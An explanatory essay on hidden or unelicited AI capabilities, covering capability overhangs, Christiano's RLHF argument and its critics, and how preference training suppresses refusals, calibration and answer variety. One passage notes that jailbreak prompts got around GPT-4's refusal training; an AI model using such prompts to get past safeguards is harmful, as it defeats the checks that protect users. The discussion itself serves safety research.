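# Do hidden or unreleased AI capabilities lead to underestimation and sudden jumps?

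## What it means for a model's ability to be hidden

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and outside researchers test these models in mathematics, programming, science and many other fields. A test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and the model may be able to do more. A developer may also hold a stronger model that outsiders cannot test. The difference between what AI can do and what observers have seen it do is a capability gap.

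While such a gap lasts, it could lead forecasters and governments to underestimate AI. If it then closes because someone finds a better way to use a model, or because a developer releases one it had kept back, AI may seem to leap ahead even though the underlying ability had grown steadily. These two effects arise under different conditions, so a gap can cause underestimation for years without ever causing a jump.

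### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text the developer supplies. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It is awkward to use because it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, as real documents do.

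All training after that point is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model writes several responses to the same request, people rank them, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers repeat the cycle with fresh rankings. Many now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, says that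 models learn form from imitation, taste from preference training and judgment from checkable rewards.

Post-training took far less time than pretraining for Olmo 3, a model whose developers published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the larger version took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 chips. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine, even though the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. An ability that needs only post-training to appear can therefore surface within days once somebody has the recipe, but the 56 days leave out the research needed to find that recipe. The team also blurred the line between the stages by deliberately putting instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of the base model's training. So comparing a recent base model with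 its finished version means comparing two models that have both had some training in how to answer.

A finished model usually runs inside a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. The harness builds prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and keeps track of a task over many steps. The same model can therefore do rather different things in different products.

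### Ability and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a person can do from what the person does on a given test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this distinction to language models. Performance is how closely behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence, or ability, is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can have the ability and still fail a test from nerves, or lack it and pass by cheating.

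Millière and Rathkopf identify obstacles that can hide a model's ability, much as nerves can hide a person's. A test may demand an unrelated skill. Researchers can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each. Comparing probabilities often gives better results because the model doesn't have to judge sentences to show that it tracks agreement. A model may also have too little computation available. It can fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps, just as a person may need pen and paper for a sum. Finally, other things the model has learned can interfere. In small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), memorised answers can still spoil the test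 results after a general method is in place.

A failed test is thus weak evidence of inability. But the idea of "ideal conditions" needs a limit, or every model would have every ability that enough further training could give it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is clear but probably too strict. Training on a few hundred examples of the right format can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and it seems odd to say that those examples taught the model everything it then does.

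Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the line with a scale. They ask how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

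C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program P includes whatever a person adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. No one can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers search for short programs and treat the shortest they find as an upper bound. Their tasks covered school mathematics, translation and following instructions, and on some of them 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Base models could also reach the top scores, but they typically needed megabytes to gigabytes of additions, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. So "the base model could already do it" can be true even when getting it to do so takes a lot of work. The measure also leaves out the time spent searching, which is what matters for hidden abilities. A one-line prompt counts as very little information even if people need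 two years to find it.

A model may also solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others, which makes it harder to say whether an ability is hidden. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes ability on each problem as a probability of success, running from practically zero to reliably solvable. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This ability is usable if a program can recognise a correct answer, but close to worthless otherwise. Whether to call it hidden therefore depends on how many attempts the observer can run and whether they can check the answers.

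### How an ability stays out of sight

Post-training can suppress an ability that the base model had, either deliberately, as when a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or as a side effect. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that preference training lowered scores on some benchmarks and that mixing pretraining updates back in reduced these drops without eliminating them. A lower score does not show whether the ability is gone or only suppressed, and the ability counts as hidden only if someone can recover it.

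An ability can also stay hidden because nobody has found the prompt, tool or light training that brings it out. This search is usually called elicitation. It has no natural end point, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

An ability may also be known to a company's staff but hidden from outsiders. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medalist. Outsiders heard about the result but could not use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the case, adds that the public and policymakers know particularly little about systems that companies use internally. When training has suppressed an ability or nobody has elicited it, the developer's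 staff may be as unaware of it as everyone else.

### The gap in numbers

Let A(t) be actual ability at time t, S(t) the ability that observers have seen, and G(t) the gap. Then

S(t) = A(t) − G(t)

and shown ability rises at the rate of actual ability minus the rate at which the gap grows. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on an index that combines many tests into one score, and suppose the gap is a steady 7 points. Observers then see every level of ability half a year late (7 divided by 14). They underestimate AI throughout, yet the line they draw has exactly the right slope, and no jump ever appears in it.

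Whether shown ability jumps depends on how fast the gap closes. If the 7-point gap between actual and shown ability closes within one month, shown ability rises by about 8.2 points that month, even though actual ability grows by only its usual 1.2 or so. If the gap closes evenly over two years, shown ability grows by 17.5 points a year instead of 14, and observers see a somewhat faster trend.

Gaps can also widen, as *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found for readers of academic studies that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor placed the models from 12,668 papers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of the kind just described, and compared each with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, a lag of nine months if progress is 14 points a year, and the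 gap grew by about 4 points a year. However, most papers do not state when the testing took place. Among the 746 that do and whose models have a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three months, so the true gap for the whole literature could be well below 10.45 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change, but they do establish that readers can miss an ability that is not secret.

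G can also be negative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better on tests than in practical work, partly because some test questions have leaked into their training data. An observer who takes test scores as a measure of usefulness will overestimate AI, and a better test will make progress appear to slow.

Each kind of task has its own A, S and G, although the discussion so far treats ability as one number. The same survey calls current abilities "jagged" because systems that excel on hard tests still fail at some basic tasks. If an index were a plain average over ten fields, a sudden gain of 70 points in one field and none in the others would raise it by 7. The index would show half a year of progress, even though people who work in that field would be right to call the gain a revolution.

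### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts, a research organisation, developed a way to measure such breaks for technology in general. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new device brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A discontinuity of at least ten years is "moderate", and one of at least 100 years is "large". The researchers call a discontinuity "robust" only if they also judge that the earlier trend was clear enough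 for the new point to be a real departure from it.

In the example above, observers see seven months of progress in the month the gap closes. Subtracting the month that passed leaves a jump of six months, the same as the delay before it. Whenever a constant gap closes completely and at once, the jump is as large as the earlier underestimate, measured in time. If the gap had been widening, the jump would look larger. For example, if it grew by 4 points a year until it reached 7 points, observers would have taken progress to be 10 points a year, and compared with that slower trend, the same month would look like a jump of nearly nine months.

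Six months falls far short of AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate discontinuity, which is ten years of progress at the earlier rate. At this rate, ten years would be 140 points, while Gringras and Salahshoor put the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, models one major version and one tier apart, at 7.9. The thresholds suit ships and explosives; nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress. AI Impacts studied 38 trends, picked because they looked likely to contain discontinuities, and found ten events that produced a large and robust one. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, the 2012 program that transformed image recognition, passed even the ten-year mark, although the image-recognition data went back only two years before AlexNet. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts is unconvinced that large discontinuities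 are more likely in AI than in other technologies, but calls the question open. For language models, months are a more useful unit, and a jump here means a rise well above the earlier trend, measured in months or years of progress at the earlier rate.

Subtracting the elapsed time matters a good deal for withheld models, because infrequent releases can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a developer's models improve steadily by 14 points a year and it releases one each year. The public sees a 14-point step with each release, but each step is a year of progress after a year of waiting, so none of them is a break in the trend.

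The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that hidden abilities lead to sudden jumps. This claim depends on four conditions. The ability must exist before anyone shows it, observers must miss it, something must then reveal it quickly, and the trend must jump when actual ability did not. The last condition is the hardest to check because outsiders have a record only of S. A new training method that draws out an old ability can look the same on a chart as one that creates a new ability. One way to tell them apart is to apply the new prompts, tools or light training to an older model. If the older model improves about as much, it already had at least part of the ability.

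## The argument that hidden ability leads to abrupt change

Paul Christiano made this argument while defending his work on RLHF, which he helped develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards better ways of making AI do what people want. Some people in AI safety later objected that RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer by making language models more useful and profitable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano replies that RLHF made little difference to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good responses works nearly as well, and that other people would soon have developed it anyway. He adds that even successfully holding RLHF back would have gained little, because people would "implicitly underestimate the capabilities of AI systems for longer". Progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they saw their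 mistake.

### From underestimation to abrupt change

The argument assumes that a model without RLHF can do more than most people see. Commenters on Christiano's post who had used OpenAI's models described something similar. They could ask a post-trained model a question directly, but to get an answer from a base model they had to write the opening of a document whose natural continuation would contain it, and even then the model often repeated itself. This supports the assumption for post-training in general but not for RLHF in particular, because the post-trained model they had in mind had learned by imitating highly rated responses.

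Christiano also assumes that money and effort follow what people see. The previous section treated actual ability, A, as growing on its own while the gap, G, hid part of it. In Christiano's account, actual ability grows faster when shown ability, S, is higher, because impressive models attract investors and researchers. In symbols,

dA/dt = f(S) = f(A − G)

where f rises with S. A gap therefore slows real progress for as long as it lasts. When the gap closes, shown ability rises at once by G, and actual ability then starts to grow faster. So "abrupt change" covers both a jump in appearances, which can happen in days, and a real acceleration, which takes longer because companies need time to raise money, build data centres and hire.

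The gap must also be temporary to cause an abrupt change. Christiano thinks it is, and calls it unrealistic to hope that nobody will use RLHF because nobody thought of it. Similarly, he argues that if caution keeps spending on training runs low today, companies can increase it faster later because they start from a lower level. He would rather see the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

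Finally, he assumes that most useful safety research will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he would rather have slow progress late than early. He thinks these effects together cancel most of the benefit of delaying AI by avoiding RLHF.

His two replies to the critics are in some tension. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, avoiding RLHF would hide very little ability. The replies fit together better as alternatives: either RLHF made little difference, or it made a large one and holding it back would have built up an overhang.

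In this argument, RLHF reveals ability, but some people claim that it hides ability instead. In one anecdote, the base version of GPT-4 recognised the engineer Eric Drexler from a text he was drafting with it, and the person who told the story expected such abilities to be hard to find in a chat model after RLHF. Both claims can be true of the same model, because RLHF can make it much easier to get a working program out of the model while making the model less likely to guess who is writing. Whether RLHF widens or narrows the gap therefore depends on the ability and the users.

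### ChatGPT as a test case

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months before Christiano's post, and it soon became the main example in the debate. A commenter named Oliver argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Oliver compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, and he credited RLHF with most of that effect.

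Christiano instead blamed "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality". OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse with ordinary users and made it easy to try, while most people hadn't followed progress since GPT-3 or even realised how good GPT-3 was. He thought a model trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought the gap would have closed without ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4, which came out less than four months later, in March 2023.

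Developers had been able to use a similar model, text-davinci-002, since about March 2022, some eight months before ChatGPT. OpenAI released its successor, text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF, only days before ChatGPT. One commenter who had worked with these models most days for a year saw a large improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one after that. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, but tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly judged it better.

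These impressions can't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 may have had other improvements. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations. But developers had access to a fairly similar model for eight months while the wider public paid little attention, which is decent evidence that many people had overlooked an existing ability.

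The argument resumed in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies. Oliver relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not. One guess in the same thread was that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones. If that is right, RLHF could have helped make ChatGPT famous without adding much ability, because a company will hesitate to give millions of people a model that keeps embarrassing it.

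Oliver and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they discussed numbers. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would arrive one to four weeks later. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Even by Oliver's guess, a very large jump in public perception brought actual ability forward by less than four months.

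### Whether closing an overhang differs from making progress

Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought the argument dangerous. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) denies that there is a clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Developers then began training models to reason this way, which made the models considerably more capable. Conjecture thinks it was good that the technique's obscurity slowed AI down for those years. It adds that nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which model, so revealing a new ability is a gamble.

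Christiano disputed the history. He thought chain-of-thought prompting spread at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and he doubted that it came from AI Dungeon. People in AI companies had discussed the idea many times, and he thought any delay had almost no effect. He also questioned whether the gain was large, since neither ChatGPT nor the leading programming systems of the time depended on training models to reason in steps. That last point is weaker now, because in 2024 developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. His point about timing still holds. A prompt that doesn't help a weak model reveals no hidden ability in it, so not all the years when only a few people knew the technique count as years of hidden ability.

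Another commenter asked why Conjecture's main point, that closing an overhang and discovering a capability are the same act, was an objection. Christiano could agree with it and still claim that the act has a benefit as well as a downside. However, the point makes it harder to show that hidden ability caused any particular jump, because discovering an ability doesn't by itself prove that it existed earlier.

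Conjecture also argued that small steps taken early have large effects later, because progress grows exponentially, at least for a while. An early step does add more to the level of ability as time passes, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. Suppose ability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% today. In ten years, ability will still be 10% higher than it would have been, and because ability will have grown about a thousandfold, the absolute lead will be about a thousand times larger too. But each milestone will arrive only log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years sooner, or about seven weeks. A commenter noted that the "small" step in Conjecture's graph equaled a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

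### What a year of delay is worth

In his reply to Conjecture, Christiano imagined a discovery that makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would. He thought it plausible that this would bring later, dangerous systems forward by only half a year. More impressive AI speeds up investment, chip supply, the training of researchers and product development, but all of these still take time. The world therefore loses a year now and gets half a year back later, when progress is slower than it would have been. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the gain offsets the loss.

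More generally, let r be the share of the lost year that comes back and w the value of a later year relative to a present one. The net effect, measured in present years, is

rw − 1

which is zero when r = 0.5 and w = 2. If only a quarter of the year comes back, later years must be worth four times as much. Christiano thought most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth of work done closer to catastrophe, although he put the average difference lower. Even so, he did not conclude that faster progress was good. He thought it had probably been beneficial until about GPT-3 and harmful since, just less harmful than people assume when they ignore the time that comes back.

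The same numbers give a rough idea of how abrupt the later change would be. Suppose the dangerous systems are four years away if the ability stays hidden. If the discovery happens today, AI looks as it otherwise would a year from now, and the remaining three years' worth of progress takes three and a half years. If the ability stays hidden, that same progress takes three years, which is about 17% faster. This fits Christiano's prediction of faster change, but the change is hardly abrupt. A jump would require the gap to close quickly, and the example doesn't show whether it would.

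One commenter said that closing an overhang would be obviously good under two conditions. First, someone must be almost certain to close it eventually. Second, closing it early must not otherwise affect later progress, which means that impressive demonstrations don't attract more investment, nobody learns more from having the better system for longer, and the overhang isn't the only remaining obstacle to AGI. As an example, the commenter imagined a button that delivers half of all the remaining research at once and then stops research until the world has caught up with the original schedule. Pressing it would give people time to study advanced systems without bringing AGI any closer.

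Christiano's own argument rules out those conditions. If underestimation slows progress because people invest according to what they see, then revealing an ability early must increase investment early. On his view, closing the gap therefore always has a downside, and whether the benefits outweigh it depends on r and w, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

### Whether the gap has grown since GPT-4

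The dispute returned in 2025 with *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, by Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at Conjecture. He argues that most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after OpenAI released it. Because companies have since put far more work into building the next model than into exploring the last one, he concludes that today's models must also have many undiscovered abilities. If so, a rule requiring developers to stop when tests reveal a dangerous ability could take effect too late, because the model may already be well beyond that level of ability.

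A commenter replied that the gap had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because companies now use large amounts of reinforcement learning, which should bring out ability reasonably well on the kinds of tasks they train on. Models may still underperform on messier work whose results are hard to check. But their scores on checkable tasks give a rough ceiling for how well they could do on messy work, cautiously assuming that better elicitation would bring it up to the same level. The commenter also thought that using far more computing time per task might show abilities 6 to 12 months early, at a much higher cost.

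Alfour answered that the gap had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that people consistently underestimate it. When asked for an example of something useful that current models could do with better elicitation, he listed methods, such as better prompts, further fine-tuning and better software around the model, but no task. He said people would learn much more about using these models over the next three years, as they had over the previous three. The questioner was unconvinced, having seen models fail at tasks such as fixing difficult bugs because they seemed to lack intelligence.

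Alfour is probably right that people will find new uses for today's models, but this is little evidence of the gap's size and none of whether it is growing. Neither side had measurements of the total gap. A better question, proposed by another participant, is whether the leading models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. If a model from a year ago could, the gap at that time was worth at least a year of progress.

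The gap may also vary widely between kinds of work. Several commenters observed that companies put much more effort into programming, which earns them money, than into tasks such as running a shop. Anthropic had one of its Claude models manage a small shop and attributed many of the model's mistakes to missing tools and instructions. So the gap could have narrowed in programming since GPT-4 but stayed wide in areas where few people have tried as hard.

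### Overlooking abilities that are already public

People can underestimate AI even when nobody conceals anything. An essay in TIME in January 2025 argued that progress had become "invisible to most people". In June 2023, the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of questions in a test of PhD-level science. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human experts on it, and in December the company announced that o1's successor, o3, had done better still. Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, and several major outlets ran headlines around the time of the announcement suggesting that AI was slowing down. Most users don't ask graduate-level science questions, so they had no reason to notice the improvement, and they still saw chatbots make elementary mistakes.

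The press coverage is weak evidence because OpenAI announced o3 five days before Christmas and had not yet released it, so outsiders could read the scores but not try the model. The explanation about users is more convincing, and it applies equally to models that anyone can use.

Transformer's *The unseen acceleration*, from the end of 2025, makes a similar case. The best model available at Christmas 2024 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks of up to 41 minutes, on a measure from the research organisation METR. A year later the figure was 2 hours 53 minutes, about four times as long. Yet OpenAI reportedly found that better models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions older models already answered well enough. The year's gains were clearest in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision and which most journalists and policymakers don't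 use.

In this situation each audience has its own S. A programmer who used the new agents every day, or a researcher who followed METR's chart, saw ability rise step by step through 2025. Someone who used ChatGPT to choose films saw almost none of this. If a later product brings the same ability into that person's work, they will experience a jump that the programmer doesn't. ChatGPT may have had a similar effect on people who had never tried GPT-3. Forecasters can avoid this surprise by looking at public results, unless a developer has kept the model to itself or nobody has found the ability yet.

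## What preference training suppresses

RLHF made language models much easier to get answers from, but it may also keep them from showing some of what they learned in pretraining. It teaches them to refuse some requests, and it can also make them overconfident and make their answers less varied. Whether the training hides an ability or destroys it depends on what it changes inside the model.

### How RLHF changes a model's probabilities

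A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that it gives response y to request x before RLHF begins.

The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. It gives each response a score, r(x, y), and the difference between two scores serves as a prediction of which response people will prefer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

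Equal scores predict that people will pick each response half the time, and a 2-point lead predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The language model then trains on these scores. If π stands for its new probabilities, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

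The first term is the average score of the responses the model now writes. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart, and β sets how much the drift costs. If the model could take on any probabilities at all, the best possible result would be

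π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

So the ideal product of RLHF is the old model with its responses reweighted. The exponential is never zero, so any response the old model could give remains possible, though it may become extremely rare. Suppose the old model answered a certain question half the time and declined half the time, and the reward model gives declining a score 10β higher than answering. The new model will answer about once in 22,000 attempts, so an ordinary test would miss the ability.

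The formula also suggests why a change of prompt can bring such an ability back. Suppose the model has already written the opening words of a response, and every way of finishing it would earn the same score. The exponential is then the same for all of them and cancels out, so the model continues exactly as it would have before RLHF. RLHF has then changed only how often the model begins a response that way.

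Real training falls short of this ideal. It adjusts weights that many abilities share, and it can measure the penalty only on the requests in its training set. If none of those requests involves chess, the objective does not directly protect the model's chess ability. The mathematics therefore shows that RLHF can leave an ability intact but rarely used, but does not guarantee that it will.

### Whether the old ability survives in the weights

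In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for suppressed abilities inside small models. They used ordinary fine-tuning instead of RLHF and chose tasks simple enough that they knew exactly what each model had learned.

In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version the letter was almost always *a*. The researchers then trained the model to count *b* instead, using strings in which *b* often occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could take the shortcut of counting *a* and adding one. After this training it did badly when asked to count *a*, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back. The researchers could also read the correct number of *a*s from the model's internal activity with a linear formula. They call the small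 change from the second round of training a "wrapper" around an ability that is still there.

Retraining the models brought the old skill back within 100 to 1,000 steps in most cases. The hardest case took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never had the skill, so the head start was modest.

In a second set of experiments, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, trained them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the ability, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Some of the removal methods had barely worked, leaving twists in up to 69% of the stories before retraining began.

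These results suggest that what a model learns in pretraining will probably survive later training if that training is gentle. In some of the counting experiments, the larger of the two learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, did more damage. A large chat model also goes through far more varied training than these small models did, so the experiments cannot establish how much of its pretraining survives.

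### Refusals

Refusals are the clearest case of suppression because developers train them deliberately. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes using GPT-4 to grade responses against a written rubric. The grader classified each response as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer, and the result became an extra reward during RLHF. An early version of GPT-4 gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, while the version released in March 2023 declined. The training also removed some refusals, such as the early version's refusal to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

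GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but people could still get around its preference training with specially designed prompts, called jailbreaks. The model still had the ability to answer, so evaluators also test versions that don't refuse.

### Knowledge and confidence

If RLHF hid a large share of what a model knows, it should lower the model's exam scores. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams, and its average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 16.4 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

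Post-training changed GPT-4's confidence much more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. On a sample of MMLU questions, the base model was close to perfectly calibrated across the range of probabilities, but the post-trained model was much less well calibrated.

The formula for RLHF shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and these probabilities are accurate. People prefer correct answers, so the reward model scores A higher, say by 4β. The odds of A rise from 7 to 3 to about 127 to 1, or a probability of 99%. A is still the most likely answer, so the model's exam score stays the same, but a user who looks at the probabilities can no longer tell that the answer will be wrong three times in ten.

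In everyday use, the same change can even make the model look more knowledgeable. If the base model picks answers at random according to its probabilities, it will be right 58% of the time on such questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). After RLHF it picks A nearly every time and is right about 70% of the time, although it has learned no new facts.

OpenAI's comparison is thus good evidence that RLHF conceals uncertainty and that it doesn't conceal a great deal of knowledge. But in an average, gains on some exams can offset losses on others, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can write a long program or an original story. GPT-4 is also from 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

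RLHF considerably improved GPT-4's score on one test, TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answers are wrong, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The base model had scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained the test questions. A base model is trained to predict what people write, so it is likely to repeat a common saying even if it has also learned that the saying is false.

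GPT-4's calibration looks good in some measurements, such as those in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which used practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. This shows that a stronger model can be much better calibrated than its predecessor, but because the comparison is between two generations of models, it doesn't show how much calibration either model lost in post-training.

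Newer evidence of overconfidence comes from forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, each before and after post-training. The models saw the first 60 points of a simulated epidemic, in which infections grew exponentially. Later, outside the part they saw, a public-health intervention brought cases down. Each model continued each of 100 such series ten times, and the researchers compared the spread of its forecasts with what happened. Their measure was the continuous ranked probability score:

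CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most z, y is the actual result, and 1[z ≥ y] equals one when z is at least y and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that puts a lot of probability far above the actual result gets a very high score.

Post-training made little difference to forecasts 16 steps ahead. At 210 steps ahead, it made the smaller model's error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series, and the larger model's on 63%. The median error rose by 19% in the smaller model and about 34-fold in the larger one. On series that grew in a straight line, post-training never made the 210-step error ten times larger, and the larger model's median error did not change.

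The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta's post-training also includes instruction training, safety filtering and work on answer format, and Meta does not release the intermediate versions. The prompt format could also explain the result, since the models had to continue bare lists of numbers, which resembles pretraining more than conversation. But the larger post-trained model handled straight-line series in the same format as well as its base model did, so an unfamiliar format alone is unlikely to be the cause. Something in post-training seems to have made the models more likely to predict that exponential growth would continue.

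Post-training worsened a forecasting weakness that also grew with model size, so undoing the post-training would not produce an excellent forecaster. On the epidemic series, the larger base model's average error was already about 22 times as high as the smaller one's, after the researchers set aside the most extreme results.

Merrill and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and forecasts in finished models from several companies. Asked what had been happening in countries with hyperinflation, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. But telling models which country and period they were forecasting did not reduce the tendency of more capable models to do worse. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. For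 COVID-19, naming the disease reversed the pattern, so more capable models forecast better. A short prompt can therefore get models to use what they know in one field but not in another.

Many forecasting benchmarks would fail to detect this problem because they test only whether a model can predict if a number will pass some threshold. On a strategy game, the more capable models did better by that standard even though their full range of long-term forecasts was worse. Observers who relied on such a benchmark would overestimate these models.

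### Variety of answers

The reward model scores one response at a time, so it doesn't reward variety. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β, preserves variety. Suppose someone asks for a random digit and the starting model gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance. If the reward model scores 7 higher than every other digit by 2β, the ideal RLHF model will answer 7 about 45% of the time, which makes it bad at choosing at random even though no single answer is wrong.

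In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found similar narrowing in several kinds of task. Post-trained models preferred 7 when asked for random numbers. They also did worse than base models at rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, where a player must be unpredictable, and in some situations their moves were almost fully predictable. An opponent can exploit such patterns. For example, someone who plays rock 90% of the time will lose nine games in ten to an opponent who always plays paper. In creative writing, the post-trained models favoured pleasant text over original text.

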